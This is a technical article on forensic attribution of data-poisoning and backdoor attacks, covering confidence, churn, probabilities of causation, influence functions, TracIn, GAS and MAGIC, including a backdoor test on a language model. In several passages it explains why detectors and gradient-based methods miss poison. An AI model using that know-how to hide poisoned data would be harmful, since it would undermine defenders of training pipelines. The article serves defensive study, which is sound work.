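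The detector also missed weak backdoors. When 30 images, or 0.06% of the training data, were poisoned, the backdoor worked 66% of the time, but the anomaly score was zero. Such a backdoor could easily have changed the prediction being investigated. Even when the detector correctly flags a backdoor, that does not explain any single prediction.

### What one model's confidence measures

The deployed model in the invented example assigns "dog" a probability of 0.83. That number measures how strongly the model favours "dog" over "bird", whatever the reason. It is weak evidence about the cause, as two models from the eight-seed table show. When trained with the suspect set, the models with seeds 2 and 7 are about equally confident in "dog", at 0.71 and 0.67. Without it, the seed 2 model still predicts "dog" but the seed 7 model predicts "bird", so the suspects changed the label only for seed 7.

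Better calibration would not help. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 83 of every 100 photos it labels "dog" with a probability of 0.83 are dogs. The rest are mistakes, and calibration does not show whether poison caused any of them. One poisoned prediction would also barely change the model's calibration, since adding the misclassified target to a group of 100 such photos lowers the group's accuracy from 83% to about 82%.

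Developers can also recalibrate a finished model. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the model's scores by the same number. Dividing by 2 would lower the target's log-odds from 1.6 to 0.8 and the confidence from 0.83 to 0.69. This would not change the label, the training data or how the model was trained.

Someone might reply that poisoned predictions could still be unusual enough to stand out, even if confidence doesn't explain them. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, tested this idea as a baseline for their own method. They ranked test examples by the model's loss, once with the most certain predictions first and once with the least certain first, and checked how near the top the attacker's targets came. A score of 1 means that every target ranked above every other example. When there is only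 one target, the score is one divided by its rank, so fourth place scores 0.25. These are some of the average scores:

| Attack | Most certain first | Least certain first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altered pixel, plane labelled "bird" | 0.662 | 0.095 | 0.155 |
| Noise over the whole photo, car labelled "dog" | 0.092 | 0.192 | 0.142 |
| Burst of noise in a recording, "four" heard as "five" | 0.225 | 0.027 | 0.072 |
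| Poisoned text, a positive film review | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.044 |
| Poisoned text, a negative film review | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.068 |
| Clean-label photos, bird labelled "dog" | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.011 |

Ranking predictions by certainty worked fairly well for the one-pixel trigger and the noise in the recordings. Starting with the least certain predictions worked slightly better for the noise spread over a whole photo. For the negative review, neither order beat chance. An investigator who doesn't know the kind of attack therefore can't know which end of the ranking to search, or whether either end will help. Hammoudeh and Lowd's own method, which relies on influence estimates, did much better. But confidence can also distort those estimates, many of which miss poison that the model has learned confidently.

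### Before-and-after comparisons mix causes

Even a change in confidence between two versions of a model doesn't establish that the suspect examples caused it, because the versions may differ in other ways. The probability of "dog" for the bird photo rose from 0.09 last month to 0.83 in the new model, but other changes were made between the two versions. Based on the comparison run with the deployed model's seed, the suspect examples account for 2.6 points of the 3.9-point rise in log-odds, and the other changes account for 1.3. Attributing the whole rise to the suspect examples would overstate their effect by half.

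The mistake can be much worse. If the deployed model had used seed 2, its log-odds would have been 0.9, and the team would still have seen a confident "bird" last month, "dog" this month, and fifty strange images in the new training data. Without those images, the log-odds would still have been 0.2, so the other changes would have flipped the label by themselves. They would have accounted for 2.5 of the 3.2-point rise.

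The number of percentage points attributed to the suspects can depend on the order in which the changes are added. In the original example, the other changes raise the probability of "dog" from 0.09 to 0.27, and adding the suspects then raises it to 0.83, a contribution of 56 percentage points. If the suspects came first and added the same 2.6 to last month's log-odds, they would raise the probability from 0.09 to 0.57, a contribution of only 48 points. The contribution in log-odds is the same in either order if the effects add up, which the team would have to test with another run.

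Changed predictions can be far more common than the difference in accuracy between two models suggests. *Predictive churn* is the share of inputs that two successive models label differently. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a model with 90% accuracy and a successor with 91%. The two disagree on 1% of inputs if the new model only corrects old mistakes, and on 19% if they make entirely different mistakes. On 10,000 test photos, between 100 and 1,900 labels would change.

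Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured churn, or how often retrained classifiers disagree, on nine chemistry data sets with no attacker involved. For each data set, they trained ten classifiers on random resamples of the same training data, so that about 40% of the original examples appeared in both training sets of any pair. The accuracy of two such classifiers differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test examples. These data sets are small, with between about 300 and 4,700 training examples, and resampling changes far more of the data than removing fifty images from 50,000 does, so the experiment is closer to a routine update in which a team replaces much of its data. After such an update, changed predictions are common, and some will coincide with a suspicious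 upload by chance.

The timing of the change can help a little. If the suspect examples were all used in one late stage of training, saved checkpoints might show that the target's log-odds jumped during that stage. This would rule out causes that took effect earlier, but not the other data used in the same stage. If the suspect examples were shuffled in with the rest of the training data, there is no single stage to check for a jump.

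### Unstable photos flip with or without poison

Borderline photos, whose labels may change with a new seed, are also easier to poison.

Xu and colleagues measured this in the September 2026 version of their study. They trained 100 clean CIFAR-10 models for 40 passes through the data and recorded how often the models labelled each test photo correctly throughout training, a share they call *ergodic prediction accuracy*. For each of the ten classes, they selected the 50 most stable and 50 least stable photos by this measure. They then attacked each selected photo towards each of the nine wrong labels in eight separate trials, for a total of 72,000 attacks. Poison made up 1% of the training data.

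For planes, the attack succeeded 93.83% of the time on unstable photos and 47.28% of the time on stable ones. The average of 78.94% in their earlier test, which used the first 100 plane photos in the test set, hides this difference. Three photos of cars illustrate the range:

| Share of correct labels in clean training | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 22% |
| 67.8% | 90% |
| 2.8% | 99% |

Clean models almost never labelled the last car correctly, so a wrong label for that photo needs no attacker to explain it.

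Even with far more poison, attacks on stable photos did little or no better than attacks on unstable ones. In a further test on ten photos of each kind, attacks on unstable photos succeeded 70% of the time with 0.1% poison. Attacks on stable photos succeeded 64% of the time with 1% poison and 73% of the time with 5%.

The predictions that poison is most likely to change are also the most likely to change without it. Suppose, with invented rates for clean models, that retraining without poison gives the attacker's label to a plane photo with a stable prediction 0.1% of the time, and to one with an unstable prediction 30% of the time. With poison, the rates are about 47% and 94%. Poison then makes the wrong label about 470 times as likely for the stable photo, but only about three times as likely for the unstable one. The wrong label is therefore much stronger evidence of poison on the stable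 photo, even though the attack works half as often there.

It's tempting to use the old model's confidence to tell the two kinds apart, on the theory that a photo the model was sure about must have been stable. Xu and colleagues tested this with plane photos that they poisoned towards "bird". They compared very stable photos with somewhat less stable ones about which the finished clean model was nevertheless highly confident:

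| Photos | Share of correct labels in clean training | Clean model's final confidence in "plane" | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very stable | 99.6% | 0.9985 | 47% |
| Less stable | 92.5% | 0.9999 | 91% |

The finished model was slightly more confident about the photos that were easier to poison. Its final confidence did not show how much its predictions had varied during training.

Retraining identifies unstable predictions more reliably than a single model's confidence does. Prastalo and Jablonka trained one extra model for each data set and ranked the test examples by how much its predictions differed from the first model's. The top 30% of this ranking contained between 58% and 100% of the examples whose predicted labels flipped in other retrainings. On every data set, this worked better than ranking by predictive entropy, which measures how evenly a single model spreads its probability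 across the labels.

Stability during training is also a limited guide. Xu and colleagues found that its correlation with attack success across 200 randomly chosen plane photos was only −0.14 for one attack and −0.51 for another. The measure failed on TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, where in one test the attack worked on 66% of the most stable photos but only 25% of the least stable. They think the models had too few images per class to learn the task well, which made their predictions erratic. A stable photo is less likely to flip by chance, but the team still needs placebo removals for that photo.

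### A change in confidence is not a changed label

Even a real effect on confidence may not explain the mistake that prompted the investigation. At seed 2 in the invented example, the suspect examples raise the log-odds for "dog" by 0.7, which increases its probability from 0.55 to 0.71, but the model chooses "dog" with or without them.

Published attacks show that raising confidence in the attacker's label does not always change the prediction. Xu and colleagues also attacked models in which only the last layer was still learning. On stable photos, one attack raised the average confidence in the attacker's label by 0.48 but succeeded only half the time. Shafahi and colleagues' attack raised it by 0.16 on unstable photos and succeeded 28% of the time. Whether a given rise changes the prediction depends on where the confidence started and how confidence in the other labels changed.

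Poison can even make a model more confident in the right answer. Hammoudeh and Lowd took a backdoor designed to make a model label cars with a trigger as dogs, and added the trigger to photos of dogs. The poison increased the model's confidence in its already correct prediction of "dog". If an automatic clean-up mistook such a photo for the target of an attack, it would keep removing training examples until the prediction became wrong. When the researchers tried this, the clean-up removed so much good data that average accuracy fell by up to 21%.

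A predicted label can also flip when the probabilities barely change, such as when the probability of "dog" rises from 0.49 to 0.51. This is why *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* raises the question of whether disagreements between training runs reflect real differences in probability or only small variations that tip the label.

### Controlled retraining makes the difference causal

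Most of these problems arguably come from badly designed comparisons rather than from measuring confidence. If two groups of training runs differ only in whether they include the suspect set, apart from random variation, then the average difference in confidence between them is a causal effect of including that set.

The objection is correct, and the eight pairs of runs show what such a design achieves. The same runs give three different estimates:

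| Output | With the suspect set | Without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-odds of "dog" | 1.2 | −0.8 | 2.0 |
| Average probability of "dog" | 0.75 | 0.32 | 43 percentage points |
| Runs that choose "dog" | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 75 percentage points |

All three measures are valid estimates of the suspected training examples' effect, each on a different output. Log-odds is preferable because it is more precise, not because it is better at establishing cause. Both groups of training runs include the team's other changes, so the effects of those changes cancel out when the groups are compared. Instability between runs adds noise, which can be averaged out with more runs.

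Confidence is a usable measure, but an uncontrolled comparison of it doesn't establish a cause. The team still has to infer from an average over many runs what caused the mistake in one particular model, which is hardest when it can't repeat the original run.

### When the original run cannot be repeated

Suppose the team has only two separate groups of eight runs and can't match runs between the groups or to the deployed model. Seven of the eight models trained with the suspect examples predict "dog", and one of the eight trained without them also predicts "dog". How likely is it that the deployed model would have predicted "bird" if it had been trained without the suspect examples?

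This is a *probability of necessity*, which Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper originally written in 2000, define as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a supposed cause, given that both did occur:

PN = P(Y without X = false | X = true, Y = true)

Here X means that the suspects were in the training data, and Y means that the model chose "dog". The definition already takes into account that the team is investigating this model because it chose "dog".

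Let p₁ be the share of runs that choose "dog" with the suspects and p₀ the share that do so without them. If p₁ is at least as large as p₀, Tian and Pearl's limits are

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

With p₁ = 7/8 and p₀ = 1/8, the probability of necessity lies between 6/7, or about 0.86, and 1.

We can see why there is a range by imagining eight equally common kinds of training run. Seven lead to "dog" with the suspects, and one leads to "dog" without them. If that one is among the seven, the suspects were necessary for "dog" in the other six, which gives 6/7. If it is the eighth, the suspects were necessary in all seven, and they would also have turned "dog" into "bird" in the eighth. Both possibilities produce the same two rates, so we can't distinguish them by comparing unmatched groups.

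The limits on the probability of necessity depend on *exogeneity*, which means that whether the suspects were in the data is unrelated to anything else that affects the target's prediction. The team can ensure this for its own runs by deciding which ones include the suspects. The deployed model must also be comparable to those runs, with the same code, settings and other data. Without exogeneity, neither experiments nor observations of existing models can limit the probability of necessity on their own.

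Adding a second assumption, *monotonicity*, reduces the range to its lower end, exactly 6/7. Monotonicity means that the suspects never change a prediction from "dog" to "bird". This seems reasonable for images that push towards "dog", and all eight differences in the paired table are positive. Reporting the range is still safer, because training runs drift and the suspects could occasionally prevent the mistake they usually cause.

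The same average effect can lead to very different conclusions about a single model:

| "Dog" with the suspects | "Dog" without them | Average effect on the label | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 12.5% | 75 points | 0.86 to 1 |
| 90% | 60% | 30 points | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| 30% | 0% | 30 points | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 to 1 |

If the model predicts "dog" in 90% of training runs with the suspect examples and 60% without them, the examples clearly have an effect, but the deployed model would probably have made the mistake anyway. If the rates are 30% and 0%, the attack usually fails, but the suspect examples are the cause whenever the model does predict "dog". If both rates are 50%, the average effect is zero, but the examples might still have changed the label in every run, to "dog" in half of them and away from "dog" in the other half.

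Even when an attack always produces the intended label, many of those predictions might have been the same without it. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained models to distinguish frogs from airplanes, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane" to the training data. These models labelled every new handwritten zero "airplane". Models trained without the zeros divided handwritten digits almost evenly between the two labels. If they also divided zeros almost evenly, the probability of necessity under the formula is about one half.

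Tian and Pearl illustrate the gap between averages and single cases with an invented lawsuit over a patient who died after taking a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it. With these rates, the formula gives a lower limit of only 12.5%, which seems to favour the manufacturer. But among patients who choose for themselves whether to take the drug, 2 of the 1,000 who take it die, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who don't.

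According to the trial, 1.4% of all patients would die without the drug, which is 28 of these 2,000. That many died without taking it, so the two who took it and died would have survived without it, and the probability of necessity is 100%. The trial's average was misleading because the sickest patients avoided the drug, so those who took it were not typical. Retraining could mislead in a similar way if, for example, the deployed model was trained on the suspect examples in a rushed fine-tuning run that differed from the team's comparison runs.

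Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2, meaning that the outcome is more than twice as common with the supposed cause as without it. Under exogeneity, a relative risk above 2 guarantees that the probability of necessity is above one half, which meets the usual legal standard of "more probable than not". The relative risk in the invented example is 7.

However, the limits of 0.86 and 1 were calculated as if the two rates were known exactly, and eight runs of each kind are too few for that. A rough standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 45 for the relative risk. At the bottom of that interval, the lower limit on the probability of necessity is only 0.09. With 80 runs of each kind and the same rates, that lower limit would be about 0.74.

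More runs would make the two rates more precise, but they would not narrow the 0.86-to-1 range. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) notes, citing earlier examples by Pearl, that it is not generally possible to determine more than a range for this kind of probability. To get a single number, the team would have to defend the monotonicity assumption or find a way to match the runs.

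## Estimating the effect without retraining

One comparison run tests one suspect set. If the team had no suspect set and wanted to know how much each of the 50,000 training images contributed to the target's log-odds, it would have to retrain 50,000 times, and most of the differences would be smaller than the variation between seeds. Influence estimates avoid retraining by using gradients to predict the effect of removing an example. These predictions can be very good or nearly worthless, depending on the method, the length of training and the set of examples.

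### Influence functions

The classical method asks how the trained model would change if one example counted slightly more. Let R(θ) be the average training loss and θ̂ the weights at which it is lowest. If we give a training example z a little extra weight ε, training minimises

R(θ) + ε ℓ(z; θ)

and the lowest point moves to some new weights θ_ε. The slope is zero at a lowest point, so

∇R(θ_ε) + ε ∇ℓ(z; θ_ε) = 0

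When ε is small, θ_ε is close to θ̂, where the slope of R was zero. The slope of R at θ_ε is then about H(θ_ε − θ̂). Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the shift in the weights gives

θ_ε − θ̂ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂)

Each of the n training examples has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. If f is the target's log-odds for "dog", removing z changes f by about

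(1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂)

The three factors have separate meanings:

- ∇ℓ(z; θ̂) is the example's pull on the weights.
- ∇f(θ̂) is the response of the target's log-odds to a change in each weight.
- H⁻¹ reflects how weakly the rest of the training data resists the pull.

Suppose the gradient of an image's loss is 0.1 in each of two weight directions. Many training images constrain the weights in the first direction, where the curvature is 1, but few do in the second, where it is 0.01. Removing the image from a training set of n images shifts the weights by 0.1/n in the first direction and 10/n in the second. Poison that shares a rare feature with the target can therefore be influential even if its gradient is small.

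Koh and Liang brought this formula from statistics to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They also showed that simpler measures of similarity can be misleading. They trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out H⁻¹, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a particular test 7, although many of them made it harder to recognise.

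The Hessian H of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, so nobody computes it in full. Koh and Liang instead solved for H⁻¹∇f once per target, using products of H with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Multiplying the result by each training example's gradient then gives all n estimates. For logistic regression on ten classes of digits, the estimates closely matched the effects of leave-one-out retraining. The comparison for a small neural network was weaker because Koh and Liang removed an image and continued training the finished model for 30,000 steps instead of retraining from scratch.

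### Assumptions that fail in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains why neither assumption holds for most networks. Developers often stop training early, and the loss of a deep network is not bowl-shaped, so its curvature can be negative in some directions. Negative curvature reverses the sign of that direction's contribution to the estimate, and curvature near zero makes that contribution very large.

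The usual fix is to replace H with G + λI, where G is an approximation of H that never has negative curvature and λ is a small positive number called damping. In the example above, a λ of 0.1 would cut the shift in the poorly constrained direction from 10/n to about 0.9/n. The formula then always gives a finite answer, but the answer depends on the investigator's choice of λ.

Influence functions also assume that the removal is small enough for a straight-line approximation. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) found that this can fail even for logistic regression. The formula uses the curvature of the loss on the full data, but the removed examples supplied some of that curvature. Without them, the loss curves less, so the weights move further than the formula predicts. In tests on image, text and audio data, influence functions usually underestimated the effects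 of removing between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. The underestimation was worst when the model had about as many weights as training examples, or more.

Their correction divides each example's estimate by 1 − h, where h is the share of the curvature that comes from that example. If h is 0.5, the estimate doubles. They tested the correction on poisoned data by adding a mislabelled photo of a car or truck to the training set and estimating how removing it would change the model's output for the same photo. The corrected estimates were close to the results of retraining. The ordinary ones were too small, so an investigator relying on them might have concluded that the photo was not responsible.

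### TracIn

TracIn, a method from 2020, uses no Hessian. Whenever a training step uses an example, the target's loss changes slightly, and TracIn credits that change to the example. In the version that needs only saved checkpoints, which Hammoudeh and Lowd describe, the score of example z for target t is

Σ_c (η_c / b) ∇ℓ(z; θ_c) · ∇ℓ(t; θ_c)

where c runs over the checkpoints, η_c is the step size and b is the batch size. The target's loss is calculated for the label that the finished model chose, here "dog", so a positive score means that training on z pushed the target towards "dog".

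In a small invented example, a network has two weights and three checkpoints, and η/b is 0.1. The network learns the suspect image quickly, so that image's gradient shrinks, while an ordinary dog photo stays difficult and its gradient remains large.

| Checkpoint | Target's gradient | Suspect's gradient | Product | Ordinary photo's gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 5.0 | (2, 0) | 6.0 |
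| Middle | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
| Late | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.006, 0.008) | 0.005 | (2, 0) | 0.6 |
| Sum × 0.1 | | | 0.51 | | 0.78 |

Each dot product is the sum of the products of matching entries, so the first is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.0. The ordinary photo has the higher score, even though the suspect's gradient points in exactly the same direction as the target's at every checkpoint.

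TracIn adds up only the immediate effects of training steps. An early step also changes the weights that every later step starts from, and later steps may strengthen or undo its effect. A score of 0.51 therefore doesn't mean that removing the image would raise the target's loss by 0.51.

### Why confidently learned poison looks harmless

The suspect in the table is outscored because the network has learned it too well. An example's gradient shrinks as the model's error on it shrinks, so an example the model has learned confidently gets a low score. In 2022, Hammoudeh and Lowd named this effect the low-loss penalty and showed that it distorted all the gradient-based methods they examined, including influence functions and TracIn.

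Gradient-based methods are especially likely to underestimate the effect of poison because the planted examples tend to resemble one another. Once the network has learned from some of them, it is confident about the rest, so their gradients are small. Each image may then look harmless even though the group changed the prediction. The underestimate is worst for methods that use only the finished model, because the gradients have already shrunk by the end of training.

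Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated this with their 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane", planted among 10,000 clean photos of frogs and airplanes. They trained 30 networks, chose a new handwritten zero as the target for each, and ranked all the training images by estimated influence. None of the existing methods consistently ranked zeros in the top five, even though the planted zeros looked nothing like the photos and clearly controlled the networks' predictions for new zeros. Influence functions ranked frogs there instead. The networks had learned the zeros so well that the losses on the zeros were generally several orders of magnitude smaller than those on the photos.

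The remedy is to divide every gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Applied to TracIn's checkpoint version, this gives gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

Σ_c (η_c / b) cos(∇ℓ(z; θ_c), ∇ℓ(t; θ_c))

The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the invented example, it is 1 for the suspect and 0.6 for the ordinary photo at every checkpoint. The suspect's score becomes 0.30 and the ordinary photo's 0.18, which reverses their order.

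Normalising had the same effect in the experiment. Every normalised method consistently filled the top five places with zeros, and GAS produced the best ranking overall. Normalising improved some methods' scores by a factor of up to 25 on a measure of how well they ranked the planted images above the clean ones. It also helped with ordinary data. When Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the top-ranked images for an unpoisoned test photo and retrained, using the normalised rankings led to at least as many misclassifications as using the original ones.

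GAS discards the size of each example's gradient, although, as Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge, examples with large gradients do move the weights further. It is suited to finding examples that may be poisoned, but a score of 0.30 does not measure how far the target's log-odds would fall without the image.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

MAGIC, the method that Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, does estimate that fall. It gives every training example a weight w_i, equal to 1 in the original run, and calculates exactly how the final output would respond to a tiny change in each weight:

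1. Train the model with every random choice fixed, saving enough information to recreate each step.
2. Calculate how the target's output responds to each of the finished model's weights.
3. Go back one training step. Calculate how the output would have responded if each example in that batch had counted slightly more, and how it responds to the model's weights before the step.
4. Repeat until the start of training, then add up each example's contributions from all the steps.

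Unlike influence functions, this does not require training to have reached a lowest point, and unlike TracIn, it follows each step's effect through all the later ones. The predicted change from removing a set S is then

Δ(S) ≈ −Σ ∂f/∂w_i

where the sum runs over the examples in S. If the derivatives of the fifty suspect images in the invented example added up to 2.4, MAGIC would predict log-odds of 1.6 − 2.4 = −0.8 without them. The comparison run at the deployed model's seed gave −1.0.

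Fixing the random choices removes the variation between seeds, which Ilyas and Engstrom call irreducible error. This leaves only the reducible error, which a better method can shrink. If the random choices aren't fixed, even a method that perfectly predicted the eight-seed table's average log-odds without the suspect set would typically miss a single run's value by about 0.6.

Even with the seed fixed, MAGIC's predictions are accurate only if training is smooth, so that reducing an example's weight by 0.02 changes the output about twice as much as reducing it by 0.01. If the output changes erratically instead, even an exact derivative may not predict what happens when the weight falls to zero. Ilyas and Engstrom note that no method that adds up separate scores for each example can work in that case. Developers can often find a smooth variant of their training routine, but a model they have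 already deployed may not have been trained with one.

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same random seed, and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses on test examples. With 1% of the data removed, this correlation, called the linear datamodeling score, averaged 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also on the right scale, while those of the other methods were of the wrong order of magnitude. Some of the gap may come from the test, since the older methods estimate average effects across seeds and the test used only one.

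For each target, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as a training run. If the suspect set is already known, a comparison run takes less compute and is more reliable. MAGIC is more useful when there are many possible sets to consider, because a single backward pass gives predictions for every subset of the data (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*). The team could, for example, predict the effects of 999 placebo removals at the deployed model's seed without training 999 models, then retrain for a few of them to check the predictions.

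Investigating many predictions would normally take one backward pass for each. Chen and colleagues need fewer passes because they measure weighted combinations of targets and reconstruct the individual scores from the results. Their methods outperformed the alternatives they tested on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters.

### Long training runs

Longer training runs are harder to differentiate through. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic, then applied MAGIC to the loss on held-out arithmetic problems. In the model with 86 million parameters, the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, this compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, while the largest number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about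 3 × 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were not finite numbers.

Capping the growth made all the scores finite but did not make them accurate. Their correlation with retraining results was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. With only 12 subsets per seed, neither correlation was distinguishable from chance.

MAGIC worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints of a larger model, trained for 100 more steps and estimated the influence of the data in those steps only. In four such windows, the estimates correlated with the results of retraining at between 0.86 and 0.99. Multiplying gradients at a single checkpoint, as TracIn does at each of its checkpoints, gave correlations near zero. An investigator who knows that the suspect data arrived late in training could use this approach, but it cannot measure any effect the data had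 before the window began.

Even accurate scores did not carry over to other training runs. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the new rankings of the same blocks of text were almost unrelated to the old ones, with correlations of at most 0.09. A ranking from a rerun with a different seed may therefore be a poor guide to which examples mattered to the deployed model.

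### From random removals to a batch of poison

Ilyas and Engstrom's tests removed examples at random, but an investigator wants to remove fifty particular images that may all shift the prediction in the same direction. A random 1% of 50,000 images contains an average of 0.5 suspect images, and contains three or more only about 1.4% of the time. A method could therefore score almost perfectly on random removals without being tested on the effect of removing all fifty suspect images.

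MAGIC's accuracy depends on how far removing the data moves the model. It is most accurate when little data is removed, which helps because suspect sets are small. Fifty images, for example, are only 0.1% of the training data. But fifty images that all push the target towards "dog" can move its log-odds further than 500 random images whose effects mostly cancel.

Redundant poison is even harder to handle. Any method that adds up separate effects, each measured with all the other data present, can underestimate the combined effect. In the earlier example of two batches, a method that measured each batch's effect perfectly would add 0.6 and 0.6 and predict log-odds of 0.4 without both batches. The true value is −1.0, so the method would wrongly conclude that the label would still be "dog".

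Rubinstein and Hopkins's correction does not remove this limit, since it also adds up the estimates for individual examples. In their experiments with logistic regression, it predicted the effect of removing clusters of similar examples well. However, their mathematical guarantee is strongest when different examples shift the weights in nearly unrelated directions, and copies of the same poison would shift them in nearly the same direction.

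Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment shows that a group's effect can differ greatly from the sum of its members' scores. Blocks containing worked examples scored close to zero on average, because some helped and others hurt. When the researchers left out the worked examples during eight further passes through the data, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they left out the same number of random blocks. The comparison is not exact, since the scores covered only 100 steps, but adding up the scores would have predicted a far smaller effect.

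Older methods also call for caution, especially with language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* notes that several recent studies found only a weak match between influence estimates and the effects of changing the data. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* reports a backdoor test on Qwen3-8B in which ranking by gradient similarity recovered 11% to 22% of the poison, depending on the output used, compared with about 10% for random selection.

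It is safest to use an estimate to choose which sets to test. If MAGIC predicts that removing fifty images would restore "bird", the team can check this with one comparison run at the deployed model's seed. The team should also check a prediction of no effect when the images are near-copies of one another or when other poison may remain in the data.

### Training on random subsets

Another way to handle redundancy is to measure each example's effect when much of the other data is missing. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, planted 50 images with a trigger among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the same proportion as in the invented example. For a test photo with the trigger, removing up to half of the training data at random did not change the model's confidence in the attacker's label. The confidence fell only when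 even less of the data remained. Near the full data set, each poisoned image therefore seemed to have no effect. (Confidence saturates, so the log-odds might have shown a change sooner.)

They proposed the average marginal effect, defined for example n as

AME(n) = E[U(S ∪ {n}) − U(S)]

Here U is the model's output on the target after training on a subset, and S is a random subset of the other examples. To draw S, the researchers pick a rate at random (20%, 40%, 60% or 80% in most experiments) and include each example with that probability. In the two-batch example, B is absent half the time on average, so A's average marginal effect equals its Shapley value of 1.3. For larger groups, the average marginal effect equals the Shapley value if the rate is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

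Training separate models for each example would take far too much computation, so Lin and colleagues estimate all the effects together. They train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a regression that predicts a model's output on the target from the examples in its subset. They use LASSO, which sets most coefficients to zero. This suits poisoning, where a few examples out of thousands are likely to explain the output. The number of models needed grows with the number of influential examples, but only with the logarithm of the size of the data set.

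To limit false discoveries, the method adds imaginary examples to the regression. These are marked as included or left out at random, in the same way as the real ones, but were never in any training set, so any effect they appear to have is due to chance. The method then sets its threshold so that few imaginary examples would pass it.

For the 50 planted images, 96.9% of the images the method selected were poisoned on average, but it found only 54.4% of the poisoned images. In a smaller experiment with ten clean-label poisoned images, it found all ten with 96.1% precision.

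The method avoids retraining separately for each suspect, but it still requires training many models. By the researchers' formula, the 50-image experiment took about 12,500 models and the ten-image experiment about 1,000. The same models can be reused for any number of targets. Lin and colleagues also saved time by fine-tuning the original model on each subset instead of training from scratch, although the fine-tuned models start with whatever the original had learned from the poison. Grouping examples by uploader or date also reduces the work, because a group needs to be searched only if it has an effect as a whole.

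### Checking estimates against retraining

Retraining is the only way to check whether any method's predictions are right. The standard check is the linear datamodeling score, which correlates the predictions with the outputs of models retrained on subsets of the data. Models are usually retrained with several seeds per subset because the aim is to predict the average output. But variation between seeds still adds noise to the retrained outputs, which lowers the correlation even if the predictions are perfect.

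Vary and colleagues worked out by how much. Let ρ be the correlation between a method's predictions and the true average outputs, and R the number of seeds per subset. Let λ be the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is then

ρ_observed = ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

The formula applies to the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but rank correlations shrink in a similar way. From the values of λ that Vary and colleagues measured, we can calculate the highest correlation that a perfect method could expect:

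| Model and data | λ | One seed per subset | Five seeds per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT language model, QNLI (questions and answers) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 language model, WikiText-2 (Wikipedia text) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

If a method scored 0.40 with one seed per subset, its true correlation would be about 0.84 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.44 on QNLI. Comparing raw scores between data sets, or between papers that used different numbers of seeds, can therefore be misleading.

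Averaging over more seeds reduces the noise but leaves less computing time for other subsets. Vary and colleagues instead train with as few as two seeds per subset, use the difference between them to estimate the noise, and correct the correlation for it. This gave a score as accurate as the usual five-seed one with two to five times fewer training runs. The correction makes the evaluation of the method fairer, but it does not make the method's estimate for any particular suspect set more accurate.

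Testing the removal of a single example takes even more runs, because its effect is so small. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *LoRIF* on GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on 1,024 Wikipedia passages and picked 50 at random for removal. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each left out a different selected passage, for a total of 2,550 runs. Removing a passage shortened its batch from eight passages to seven and left every other batch unchanged, so the paired runs processed the remaining data in the same order.

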